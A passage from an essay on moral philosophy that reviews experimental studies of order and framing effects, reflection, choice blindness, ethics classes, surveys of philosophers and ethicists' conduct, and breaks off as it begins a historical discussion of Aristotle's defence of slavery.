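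The order of the cases also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving others than to kill one as a side effect of saving them. Pushing a man in front of a trolley uses his death as a means, while switching the trolley to a side track kills someone as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had judged the switch first, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had judged the push first.

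These philosophers may have answered too quickly, or too few of them may have been specialists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) ran a second study under conditions more favorable to expertise, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in random order. One was a switch case. In the other, the agent either pushed a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or pulled a lever that dropped someone into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

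On average, people rated using the switch 3.2 if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it second. Since 4 meant "neither good nor bad", the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the push barely changed, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The order therefore affected how many people gave both acts the same rating, which was 24 per cent of those who saw the switch first and 45 per cent of those who saw the push first.

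The order of the cases was assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. The 21-percentage-point gap therefore suggests that at least a fifth of the participants would have answered differently about whether the acts were equally bad if they had seen the cases in the other order. We can infer this without knowing whether the acts are equally bad.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect. They asked them to think of arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and descriptions of each case, then made them wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, while the others took 49. Reflection changed their answers: 39 per cent rated the two acts equally, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it reduced the effect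 of order.

The researchers also did not find a kind of expertise that helped. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it or said they had a stable opinion about it were no less affected than other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts equally when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The gap was larger among the specialists, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

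The order effect may partly come from people trying to be consistent, which philosophers admire. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and so judge it more harshly. People seeking reflective equilibrium are supposed to adjust their judgements in this way. But this person adjusts the second judgement to fit the first, and chance decided which came first. Nora's two books raised the same problem.

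### The wording of the options

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effects of framing, which means describing the same options in different words. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, for an average of 200 saved. A second version describes the same programs by how many people die. Under A, 600 die, and under B there is a three-in-four chance that all 800 die. Other participants got a similar problem about a nuclear accident.

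| Answer | First version | Share | Second version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants rating push and switch equally | Switch first | 24% | Push first | 45% |
| All participants rating drop and switch equally | Switch first | 46% | Drop first | 70% |
| Philosophers choosing the gamble | "Saved" wording | 32% | "Die" wording | 79% |
| Other academics choosing the gamble | "Saved" wording | 43% | "Die" wording | 83% |

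By the same reasoning, the wording determined the choice of nearly half the philosophers. In the study, 62 per cent of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects. Neither this knowledge nor the instruction to consider other descriptions of the case detectably reduced the effect.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such choices may be reasonable. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 will die" to mean that at least 600 will. On that reading, A is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem, but people's answers to that problem moved towards those given to the opposite wording. Experts on framing would presumably also know that the numbers are exact. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that someone may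 find another way to defend the choices.

The evidence about principles is weaker. In the 2015 study, 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch case first, and 62 per cent after seeing it second, so the large gap from 2012 did not reappear. Only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original ones and were unfamiliar with this kind of research, which is too few to show whether the 2012 result was a fluke.

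The case philosophers had read did influence their answers when researchers asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse if the harm is done face to face. Of the philosophers who had read about the lever that drops someone, 32 per cent said face-to-face harm was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. Other academics showed no detectable difference. Philosophers may have learned to make their principles fit their judgements about cases, so that an accident that affects the judgement also affects the principle, but the results are too mixed to establish this.

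### Where expertise helps

Defenders of philosophical intuitions often argue that philosophers needn't worry about studies of students, just as physicists don't worry about what the public finds intuitive in physics. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, pointed out that this argument depends on the empirical claim that training in philosophy protects people from the mistakes that students make.

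Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two models of philosophical expertise. On the master model, philosophers judge cases in their field far better than laypeople do, much as a chess grandmaster judges positions better than a beginner. On the immunity model, philosophers are only less affected by irrelevant influences than laypeople are.

The best evidence for some immunity comes from *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), which compared laypeople with people who had a degree in philosophy and worked on ethics. Everyone was given five moral scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can attract it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is swimming in between. All participants knew about both outcomes, but some rated the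 claim that Carl should make noises "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version that mentioned the fisherman being killed instead.

This change of wording clearly affected laypeople but not the ethicists. The wording of a disease problem did affect the ethicists, though seemingly less than it affected laypeople. Across all five scenarios combined, framing influenced both groups, and the difference in its effect on them was small enough to be chance. The ethicists' judgements were also close to the laypeople's, much closer than experts' are to novices' in chess or mathematics. These results count against the master model and partly support the immunity model.

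A researcher who makes five comparisons has five chances to find a difference by luck. When Schwitzgebel asked about this, Wiegmann replied that the ethicists' advantage on the disease problem would survive a correction for the number of comparisons, but their advantage on the shark problem would not. He still expected the shark result to replicate. The disease result conflicts with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier finding that philosophers had no advantage on very similar problems. The conflict might be due to differences in the samples or the texts, or to chance.

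Some reported biases in philosophers have also failed to replicate, so critics of philosophical expertise shouldn't assume that every one is real. In *Moral Intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Laypeople showed a bias of similar size in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann tested for this effect in one of their five scenarios and didn't find it in either group. They also cite another failed replication.

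A result about free will matters more for the shopkeeper's daughter, who would probably ask specialists if she wanted to know whether the burglar chose freely. Extraverts are more likely than introverts to think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) present data suggesting that personality still influences this judgment among people who have shown on a test that they know the free will debate. This doesn't show which side is wrong, but the daughter might get different answers from an extraverted specialist and an introverted one who had read the same books.

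Horvath now considers the intuitive expertise that defenders need "largely a myth". That verdict concerns snap judgements about cases, but philosophers do seem better than other people at some kinds of reasoning. The Cognitive Reflection Test contains problems like this: a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10p, but the answer is 5p. *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a study of about 4,000 people in which those trained in philosophy did up to three times better on tests like this than the rest.

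Anyone who answers 10p to the bat-and-ball problem can add up the prices and see the mistake, but there is no similar check for someone whose view of a trolley case depends on which case she read first. Philosophers may therefore have learned to catch errors that they can check for, without getting any better at catching other errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias more than reflection does, but ethics offers little feedback.

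### Asking people to think harder

Laypeople have more room for improvement, and several philosophers have argued that experiments on them measure only first reactions. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether people who reflect give different answers, and whether those answers are closer to those most philosophers accept. They ran five online experiments with about 1,800 people and four well-known cases.

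| Case | Question | Usual view among philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda reads the time off a broken clock that happens to be right | Does she know what time it is? | No |
| Kate has learned when Elizabeth I died, goes blank in an exam and gives the right year without much conviction | Does she know the year? Does she believe it? | If she knows it, she also believes it |
| A film boss adopts a profitable policy and doesn't care that it will make the films better, or worse | Did he know, or believe, that it would? | The answer doesn't depend on whether the films get better or worse |
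| John has learned that "Gödel" proved a theorem that Schmidt really proved | Whom does John mean by "Gödel"? | Gödel, who took the credit |

The researchers encouraged reflection in four ways. One group had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering. The researchers told a second group that a correct answer would double their pay, and a third that they would have to explain their answer in detail. A fourth group first solved a mathematical puzzle, which psychologists use to get people to think analytically. The remaining participants read the case and answered.

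Reflection changed people's answers very little. In the first experiment, with 179 people, none of the four methods had a detectable effect on judgements about Wanda. Extra pay and having to give reasons seemed to bring people a little closer to philosophers, so the researchers tested these two again with 264 people. This time both groups moved away from the philosophers' view, but the shift was clear only in the group that expected extra pay. In Kate's case, more than 80 per cent of those who simply read and answered said that she knew the year, but only about 30 per cent of those asked about belief said that she believed it. Reflection didn't reduce this gap. Across all the experiments, answers varied little with how long people took, or with whether they said they enjoyed analytic thinking or preferred to trust their feelings.

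The experiments could easily have missed small effects, though they would probably have detected medium ones. The participants also had little reason to care, since most earned between 20 and 50 US cents. In the experiment on Kate, the researchers excluded 233 of the 618 people for failing a test of attention or comprehension. The study also measured agreement with philosophers rather than correctness. If Williamson is correct that philosophers sometimes treat the errors of a heuristic as data, a reflective layperson might be right to disagree with them.

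The philosopher Antti Kauppinen would object that waiting a minute isn't reflection. On his view, we find out what someone really thinks only by talking to her, changing the examples and drawing out what her answers imply. Kneer and colleagues call this a thick conception of reflection and accept that they tested only a thin one, which consists of attention and effort. They doubt that philosophers usually meet the thick standard when they judge cases. They also object to defining reflection so that experimental evidence is irrelevant from the start.

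Philosophers who report what seems obvious to them about Wanda can't dismiss the study on the grounds that its participants did the same. But if the daughter gives up retributivism, it will probably be because someone showed her an argument she hadn't considered. Most of the participants had nothing new to think about, so the study suggests that more time and effort alone won't change people's judgments much.

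*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side-effect effect* (2026) returns to the pattern in the film boss's case, where people are more willing to say he knew about a bad side effect than about a good one. One explanation is that people make a mistake when they judge the bad version. The paper challenges this with three experiments designed to reduce mistakes. In the first, participants saw both versions together. The second used the Cognitive Reflection Test, and in the third, the researchers explained the effect to participants.

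Studies like these are hard to interpret. If people keep giving different answers after someone has explained the pattern, they may be stubborn, or they may never have made a mistake, because the word "know" could work differently from how philosophers think it does. An experiment on question order avoids this problem, because nobody thinks the order affects the right answers.

### Giving people arguments

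If time alone does little, perhaps people also need something worth thinking about. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). Their participants read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people condemn this but find it hard to say why. Some participants then read a strong argument that the act was acceptable. According to this argument, we evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding harms children, and the disgust gives us no reason to condemn a case where no children can result. Others read a weak argument, that the act increased the amount of love in the world.

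People who had to wait two minutes before answering judged the act more acceptable if they had read the strong argument rather than the weak one. Among people who answered immediately, the strong argument worked no better. This makes sense, since it takes time to see that one argument is better than another. The strong argument is an evolutionary debunking argument, like the one against the daughter's wish for retribution.

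However, the experiment used only one story and one pair of arguments. Another story might have given a different result, and the strong argument may have worked partly because it sounded scientific. In a companion experiment, people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test before reading moral dilemmas were more willing to accept harming one person to save several. Kneer and colleagues also used a puzzle to encourage analytic thought and found no such effect, but their cases were very different. Neither experiment by Paxton and colleagues should be treated as strong evidence unless it replicates well.

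A larger series of experiments found that reasons rarely change people's decisions. Matthew Stanley and colleagues, in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Reasons for the other option made people more likely to switch than reasons for their own, but the difference was small, and most people kept their first choice whatever they read. The first choice predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

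Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better. Stanley and colleagues think this bias partly explains why so few of them changed their minds. That may be right, but the ratings alone don't establish it. Someone who thinks promises matter a great deal may choose to keep a promise for that reason, and she will then naturally rate that reason highly. Refusing to switch can also be sensible, since in a real dilemma there are reasons for both options, and people may already have thought of the short reasons they read.

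### Defending answers one never gave

Stanley's participants knew which option they had chosen, but in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to test whether people would notice if someone reversed their answers. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current issues, on a paper questionnaire attached to a clipboard. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

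Two of the statements were on a strip of paper lightly glued to the page. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the strip stuck to the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Her marks stayed on the page, so if she had agreed that such monitoring should be forbidden, she now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked her to turn back, read some of the statements aloud and explain her answers.

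Sixty-nine per cent of the participants failed to detect at least one of the two changes. Many of them then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Some people may have noticed but been too polite to say so, and others may have had no firm opinion. The daughter would certainly notice if a form said she wanted the burglar to go free. But a later study suggests that politeness is not the whole explanation. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers about political issues and asked for their opinions again a week later. Participants had corrected only about half of the reversals, and their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give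 arguments for "their" views. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

These participants presumably would not have wanted a glued strip of paper or a false record to decide their politics. Changing someone's values through influences she would reject if she understood them is a form of value corruption. Giving reasons made the corruption worse here, because people justified a view they didn't hold and then found the justification convincing. Reflective equilibrium offers only limited protection, since it starts from a person's considered judgements, and people are evidently not always sure which judgements are theirs. A written record would help if it were protected from tampering.

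### A class about eating meat

People's answers on a questionnaire may have little to do with how they live, so Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked at what students bought for lunch in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic with a teaching assistant.

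The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat and stayed the same in the other. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the group that had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the other group.

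This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies provide, because the students weren't choosing their lunch for an experimenter. But the receipts covered only a minority of the students, and nobody knows what they ate elsewhere. The researchers also gave out food vouchers as a second measure, but few students used them, and the vouchers showed no detectable effect. The study also couldn't show whether the students' behaviour changed because of the argument, the video, the discussion or a sense that the teaching assistant disapproved of burgers.

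A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), tried to separate the effect of the argument from that of the video. All 730 students in three courses read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half of them also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not students saw the video. Among students who took the class, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases, and it didn't fall among those who hadn't taken it. The fall may have been greater among those who watched the video. Only 113 of the students had receipts that the researchers could use, so the study doesn't settle whether the argument alone would have changed what students bought.

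The effects of teaching can last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students a talk about how meat affects health and the climate, and reported in 2023 that the students bought less meat for three years. But the talk mostly presented facts, so any errors it corrected were probably factual rather than philosophical.

Differences in topic and task may explain why these classes seem hard to reconcile with Stanley's finding that people rarely change their minds. Many students had probably never thought much about factory farming, whereas someone choosing between two options in a dilemma can see the main considerations at once. The students also spent nearly an hour talking to each other. And most of them didn't change their minds. If the class caused the difference between the groups' opinions, about one student in seven agreed because of it.

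### When a change counts as a correction

None of these experiments shows that people's values improved. If another class had read the best defence of eating meat and then bought more meat, that would also have counted as an effect of teaching.

A receipt doesn't show why a student changed what she bought. One student may have corrected a mistake, because she already accepted that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure and then noticed that this applied to her lunch. Another may have felt sick during the film and stopped wanting bacon, without correcting any mistake.

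Researchers could learn more by asking students for their reasons, but the choice-blindness experiments show that people can give fluent reasons that had nothing to do with their answers. A better test would vary the quality of the argument. If students respond to a good argument about meat but not to one with an obvious gap, their change of mind depends at least partly on the quality of the reasoning. Paxton and colleagues compared arguments this way, but they had to decide for themselves which argument was strong. That is easy when an argument contains a clear fallacy, but philosophers still disagree about whether disgust at harmless incest gives us any reason to condemn it.

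Errors are easier to identify when a judgement depends on order or wording. If a philosopher would approve of the gamble after reading "die" and reject it after reading "saved", she has made a mistake somewhere unless the wording gave her a good reason. But she could remove the influence of wording either by always choosing the gamble or by never choosing it, so removing it doesn't settle which answer she should keep.

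### From minutes to years

Most of the experiments gave people a minute or two to think, and the classes gave them about an hour. The daughter spent a year reading about free will, and philosophers spend decades on a single question. Results from a delay of 15 seconds don't show that a lifetime of thought achieves nothing.

Professional philosophers provide indirect evidence about longer periods of reflection. Many of those in the 2015 study had known the trolley problem for years, and 40 per cent said they already had a stable opinion about it and the doctrine of double effect. Order still influenced their answers, which suggests that long reflection doesn't remove the effect. But they assessed their own stability, and some may have been thinking of their general theory rather than their exact rating on the 7-point scale. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising. They still doubt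 that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote one of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would have changed her verdict if she had seen the cases in a different order.

These experiments also leave out things philosophers do over the years, such as writing down their arguments, waiting for objections and replying to critics. Some writers hold that philosophers have never relied much on intuitions about cases, because they argue for their judgements. Horvath finds this plausible and recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions. An ethicist who had to explain why pushing is worse than switching would at least give her critics an argument to examine. But she may accept one of its premises because of the case she happened to read first as a student.

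More time could also make matters worse. If people can become attached within a week to a position they never held, after defending it once, a philosopher who has defended a position in twenty papers may be very attached to it. Her colleagues can correct her only if they don't share her error, and many of them will have read the same famous cases in the same order, because they used the same textbooks.

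A university could test this directly by randomly assigning each philosophy student one of two reading orders, then asking the students the same moral questions after one year and again after ten. If the two groups' answers converged, long reflection would have removed at least one accidental influence. If the answers remained different, even people who had done everything their teachers asked would have Nora's problem. The experiments on professional philosophers make a lasting difference a serious possibility, but an order effect measured a minute after people saw the cases doesn't establish that it would last for years.

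## Surveys of philosophers and studies of their conduct

If decades of reflection remove errors, professional philosophers' views should have moved closer together, and ethicists might also be expected to behave better than their colleagues. Researchers have looked for both effects.

### What philosophers believe

The best evidence on philosophers' opinions comes from the PhilPapers Surveys, which Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers they approached in 99 leading departments (47 per cent) replied to the first survey. The second repeated the original thirty questions and added seventy. It went to 7,685 philosophers who either worked in an English-speaking country or had published in English, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it.

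Four of the questions are relevant to cases in earlier sections. The first was about moral realism. In the second, respondents chose between theories of right action: deontology, which starts from duties; consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The third was about free will, where a "libertarian" thinks that we have it and that determinism is false. The fourth was whether you would survive a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact copy from new matter.

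| Answer | All, 2020 | Similar departments, 2009 and 2020 | Same people, 2009 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62% | 56%, 60% | 55%, 56% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26% | 28%, 26% | 31%, 28% |
| Deontology | 20% | 26%, 23% | 23%, 21% |
| Consequentialism | 21% | 24%, 21% | 29%, 24% |
| Virtue ethics | 25% | 18%, 18% | 16%, 19% |
| Compatibilism | 59% | 59%, 63% | 61%, 62% |
| Libertarianism | 19% | 14%, 13% | 12%, 12% |
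| No free will | 11% | 12%, 10% | 15%, 10% |
| Teletransporter: survival | 35% | 36%, 36% | 40%, 36% |
| Teletransporter: death | 40% | 31%, 34% | 33%, 34% |

These figures combine people who accept an answer with people who only lean towards it. For the three theories of right action, they leave out anyone who chose more than one. The remaining respondents gave another answer, such as that the question was unclear. The first column covers many more departments and uses slightly different counting rules, so only the other two columns can show change over time.

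People who fill in long questionnaires may differ from people who don't. Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the 2020 figures to match the gender and specialisms of everyone they had approached, and few results moved by more than three percentage points. They couldn't adjust for traits they had no record of. The questions come mostly from the English-language analytic tradition, so we can't assume that philosophers in other traditions are divided in the same way.

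Only about one philosopher in nine denies free will, but this doesn't show that the others would endorse the daughter's wish that the burglar suffer. The free will question didn't mention basic desert, and a compatibilist can think that the burglar acted freely and still deny that his suffering would be good in itself.

Overall, opinions changed little in eleven years. Bourget and Chalmers measured each "swing" by comparing the change in an answer's share with the average change across all the listed answers, so a general drift towards "other" doesn't count. Among people who took part both times, most swings were under two points. The largest was 5.9 points towards not diverting the runaway trolley. Consequentialism and the denial of free will each lost four points. These are net figures, so if fifty people became realists and fifty others stopped being realists, the swing would be zero.

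The order of questions again affected answers to the trolley question in 2020. But Bourget and Chalmers found no reliable order effect in nine other pairs of related questions they had chosen to test, so the effects on trolley judgements described earlier may be unusually strong.

### Chalmers on the big questions

Eleven years is a short time in philosophy. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) considers a longer period and argues that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions. By "large" he means as much as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He uses the questions philosophers would have considered big at the start of the period, such as how the mind relates to the body or whether there is a god, since questions often count as big today partly because people still disagree about them.

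His first premise is that philosophers have agreed on answers to these questions much less than scientists have on theirs. His second is that if philosophers haven't agreed much on any answers, they haven't agreed much on the true ones. The second premise doesn't quite follow from logic alone, because scientists might have agreed on falsehoods while philosophers slowly approached the truth. It holds if agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be on the truth as agreement among philosophers is.

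Chalmers supports the first premise with the 2009 survey. The only answer with more than 80 per cent support was that there is an external world and scepticism about it is wrong. On 23 of the thirty questions, the leading answer had less than 60 per cent. He also compares the 23 problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while none of Russell's has an answer that everyone accepts.

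The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert could pick problems precise enough to be settled by proof, while Russell was introducing beginners to the subject. Chalmers also admits that the right evidence would be similar surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909, which nobody has. Still, it is hard to believe that they would close so large a gap. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) likewise finds no convergence on the big questions, even though the amount of philosophy professionals publish has grown over the long term.

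Chalmers thinks the immediate cause of philosophers' continued disagreement is that opponents can reject a premise of almost any philosophical argument without serious consequences. For example, a compatibilist can respond to Pereboom's argument by saying that Plum is responsible after all. This may surprise people, but she can keep her theory and her job. A chemist who rejected a result that every laboratory had replicated would find that much harder. Arguments in philosophy therefore tend to lead "not to agreement but to sophisticated disagreement", in which each side drops the crude versions of its view and defends a better one.

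Philosophers have still made some progress. They have ruled out many specific theories, and they understand much better what each remaining view commits them to. But the daughter wants to know whether the burglar deserves to suffer. It is useful for her to know which premises she would have to reject to keep believing that he does, but that doesn't tell her whether she is right.

### Questions that leave philosophy

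The usual reply is that philosophers do solve problems but don't get the credit. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated from it later. If a question moves to another field whenever someone finds a reliable way to answer it, the questions left in philosophy will always look hopeless.

Chalmers accepts some of this, but he thinks the newer fields have answered only a small part of the questions philosophers considered important in 1809 or 1909. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal without settling how the mind relates to the body. The reply also doesn't explain why certain questions have stayed in philosophy, since it only describes how questions leave once they are answered.

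Some questions never move to another field because people stop asking them. Chalmers suggests this may have happened to the question of whether all people are equal, on which philosophers came to agree as the rest of society did. In 2017, Daniel Stoljar defended what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their big problems and should expect to solve more. He thinks we overlook this because a new problem on the same topic replaces the old one.

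For example, René Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and he took this as evidence that human reason isn't mechanical. Nobody could use that premise now. Philosophers still argue about mind and body, but they now use other arguments, such as one about whether someone who knew every physical fact about colour vision would learn something new on first seeing red. This is progress if measured by the arguments in use, even though the dispute itself has continued for nearly four centuries.

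*Is There Progress in Philosophy?* objects that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. Much of this disagreement is about how to count problems. The broad questions matter more for correcting values. Refuting one bad argument for retribution will change the daughter's mind only if her wish depends on that argument.

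### What disagreement implies

Disagreement limits how reliable a group can be. Pessimists, as a post on OUPblog describes, go further and infer from philosophers' disagreement that they make no progress. Stoljar's examples suggest that this doesn't follow.

Suppose 100 experts split evenly between two incompatible answers to a question. At most one answer can be true, so at most 50 of the experts are right, and someone who believes an expert chosen at random has at most an even chance of believing the truth. If the experts split evenly on ten such questions, they each get at most five right on average, however carefully they reason.

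When answers exclude each other, the share of people who are right can't exceed the share who gave the most popular answer. In 2020, 1,152 philosophers chose exactly one of the three theories of right action, and 436 of them chose virtue ethics, the most popular. If only one theory can be true, at most 38 per cent of these philosophers are right. Among those who chose survival or death in the teletransporter, the limit is 53 per cent. Among those who chose moral realism or anti-realism, it is 70 per cent, the share who chose realism. If realism is false, only 30 per cent are right.

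The calculation applies only to answers that exclude each other. Two people who disagree only about how to use the words "free will" may both be right. An idealising subjectivist would say the same of two people whose idealised selves want different things. The calculation also doesn't show that anyone is unreasonable. In the 2020 survey, 70 per cent of those who answered the question thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Even if that's true, the two people can't both be right if their answers exclude each other.

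An average also hides differences between people, and one small school of philosophers might be right about everything. Chalmers thinks that an individual can know something her peers deny. He would keep believing that he is conscious, however many philosophers rejected the idea. But he thinks disagreement prevents collective knowledge, because a community can't claim to know an answer that half its experts reject. The daughter has a related difficulty, because even if some philosophers know whether the burglar deserves to suffer, she has to find out which ones they are.

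It is unclear how far someone unsure whether God exists should defer to specialists. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 78 per cent of the philosophers of religion who gave a definite answer believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may know arguments that their colleagues have missed, or believers may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion. These figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

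### Reflection scores and philosophical views

We could test how well people reason instead of relying on their specialisms. In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Byrd (2022) gave philosophers and laypeople problems like the bat-and-ball problem and asked about their philosophical views. He recruited the 705 participants in his main study through philosophy blogs, a philosophers' mailing list and a website that pays people for small tasks. An earlier study brought the total to 1,299.

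People with higher scores were more likely to be atheists and to accept harming one person to save several in a trolley problem. But most of the links between scores and views were no longer detectable once Byrd accounted for other differences, including skill with numbers, personality, philosophical training, age and gender. Three links remained: low scorers were more likely to believe in God, and high scorers were more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world and that a name like "Santa" needn't refer to anything that exists.

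The links between test scores and people's views were probably weak. Byrd planned the main study to be large enough to detect a correlation of 0.1, the average in the earlier study. With a correlation of that size, differences in test scores account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in views.

Even a strong correlation between high scores and atheism wouldn't show that theism is an error. To conclude that low scorers are wrong about God as well as about the test questions, we would have to assume that whatever helps people with one helps them with the other. We could check this only if we already knew whether God exists. Belief might also affect the scores, or a third factor, such as a religious upbringing, might affect both. And although high scores and specialization in the philosophy of religion both seem to be signs of expertise, high scorers tend towards atheism and the specialists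 towards theism.

The same problem arises for demographic traits. If women and men differ on a moral question, at least one group probably contains people influenced by something irrelevant to the answer, but we can't tell which group from the correlation. One group may even have learned something from experience that the other has missed.

### Whether ethicists behave better

Ethicists could also disagree about theories and still have learned how to live. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked all of them about their moral views and their own behavior on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. They also checked some of the answers about behavior,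 for example by looking up voting records and by sending the professors emails that seemed to come from students, to see who replied.

Ethicists had stricter opinions on some of these matters, but they did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any of them. The gap was widest for meat. Sixty per cent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. Yet 37 per cent of ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors.

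Smaller studies had similar results. Schwitzgebel, Rust and several colleagues watched audiences at philosophy conferences and found that people at ethics sessions were about as likely as others to talk during the lecture, let the door slam or leave their rubbish behind. Audiences at environmental ethics sessions did leave less rubbish. Schwitzgebel also checked library catalogues and found that fairly obscure ethics books, the kind that mainly professors and advanced students borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

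Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the main study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and reported in 2019 that ethicists again behaved no better on most matters. This time, however, the ethicists both disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

These measures have weaknesses. Professors may misreport what they eat, and those who answer a questionnaire about morality may be unusually conscientious. Most of the conduct they cover is also minor. Someone who forgets to phone her mother may have given up a well-paid career to work for the poor, and the studies would not record that. A book could be missing because of one student or a careless librarian. The researchers also had to assume that voting and answering emails are good, though most people would probably agree.

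A more serious problem is that ethicists chose their field. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are more likely to become ethicists, and would behave worse if they had studied geology instead. In the classes on meat described earlier, where researchers assigned students at random, those who studied the topic bought less meat. One hour of discussion may have had an effect that we can't detect by comparing professors.

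Conduct is an imperfect guide to whether someone has corrected a value. An ethicist who thinks eating beef is wrong and still orders it may have corrected her opinion but lack the willpower to act on it. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist with that aim could discover that everyone behaves worse than they thought, yet not change her own behaviour much. If Schwitzgebel is right, ethicists' arguments might improve people's conduct mainly by changing what a whole society expects. Comparing ethicists with colleagues in the same universities would miss that effect, because the colleagues would have changed too.

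## Historical cases of moral error and correction

If moral arguments work by changing what a whole society expects, their effects may take centuries to appear. Slavery is the obvious case to examine, because people defended it with arguments for over two thousand years and hardly anyone would defend it now.

### Aristotle's defence of slavery

Most Greeks seem to have taken slavery for granted, but Aristotle tried to justify it. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, he mentions opponents who thought slavery unjust because it exists only by law and depends on force. His answer was roughly this:

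1. When one thing is fit to rule and another to obey, both do better if the first one rules. The soul should rule the body, for example, and people should rule tame animals.
2. Some people can follow other people's reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves.
3. So these people do better under a master, and it is just to keep them as slaves.

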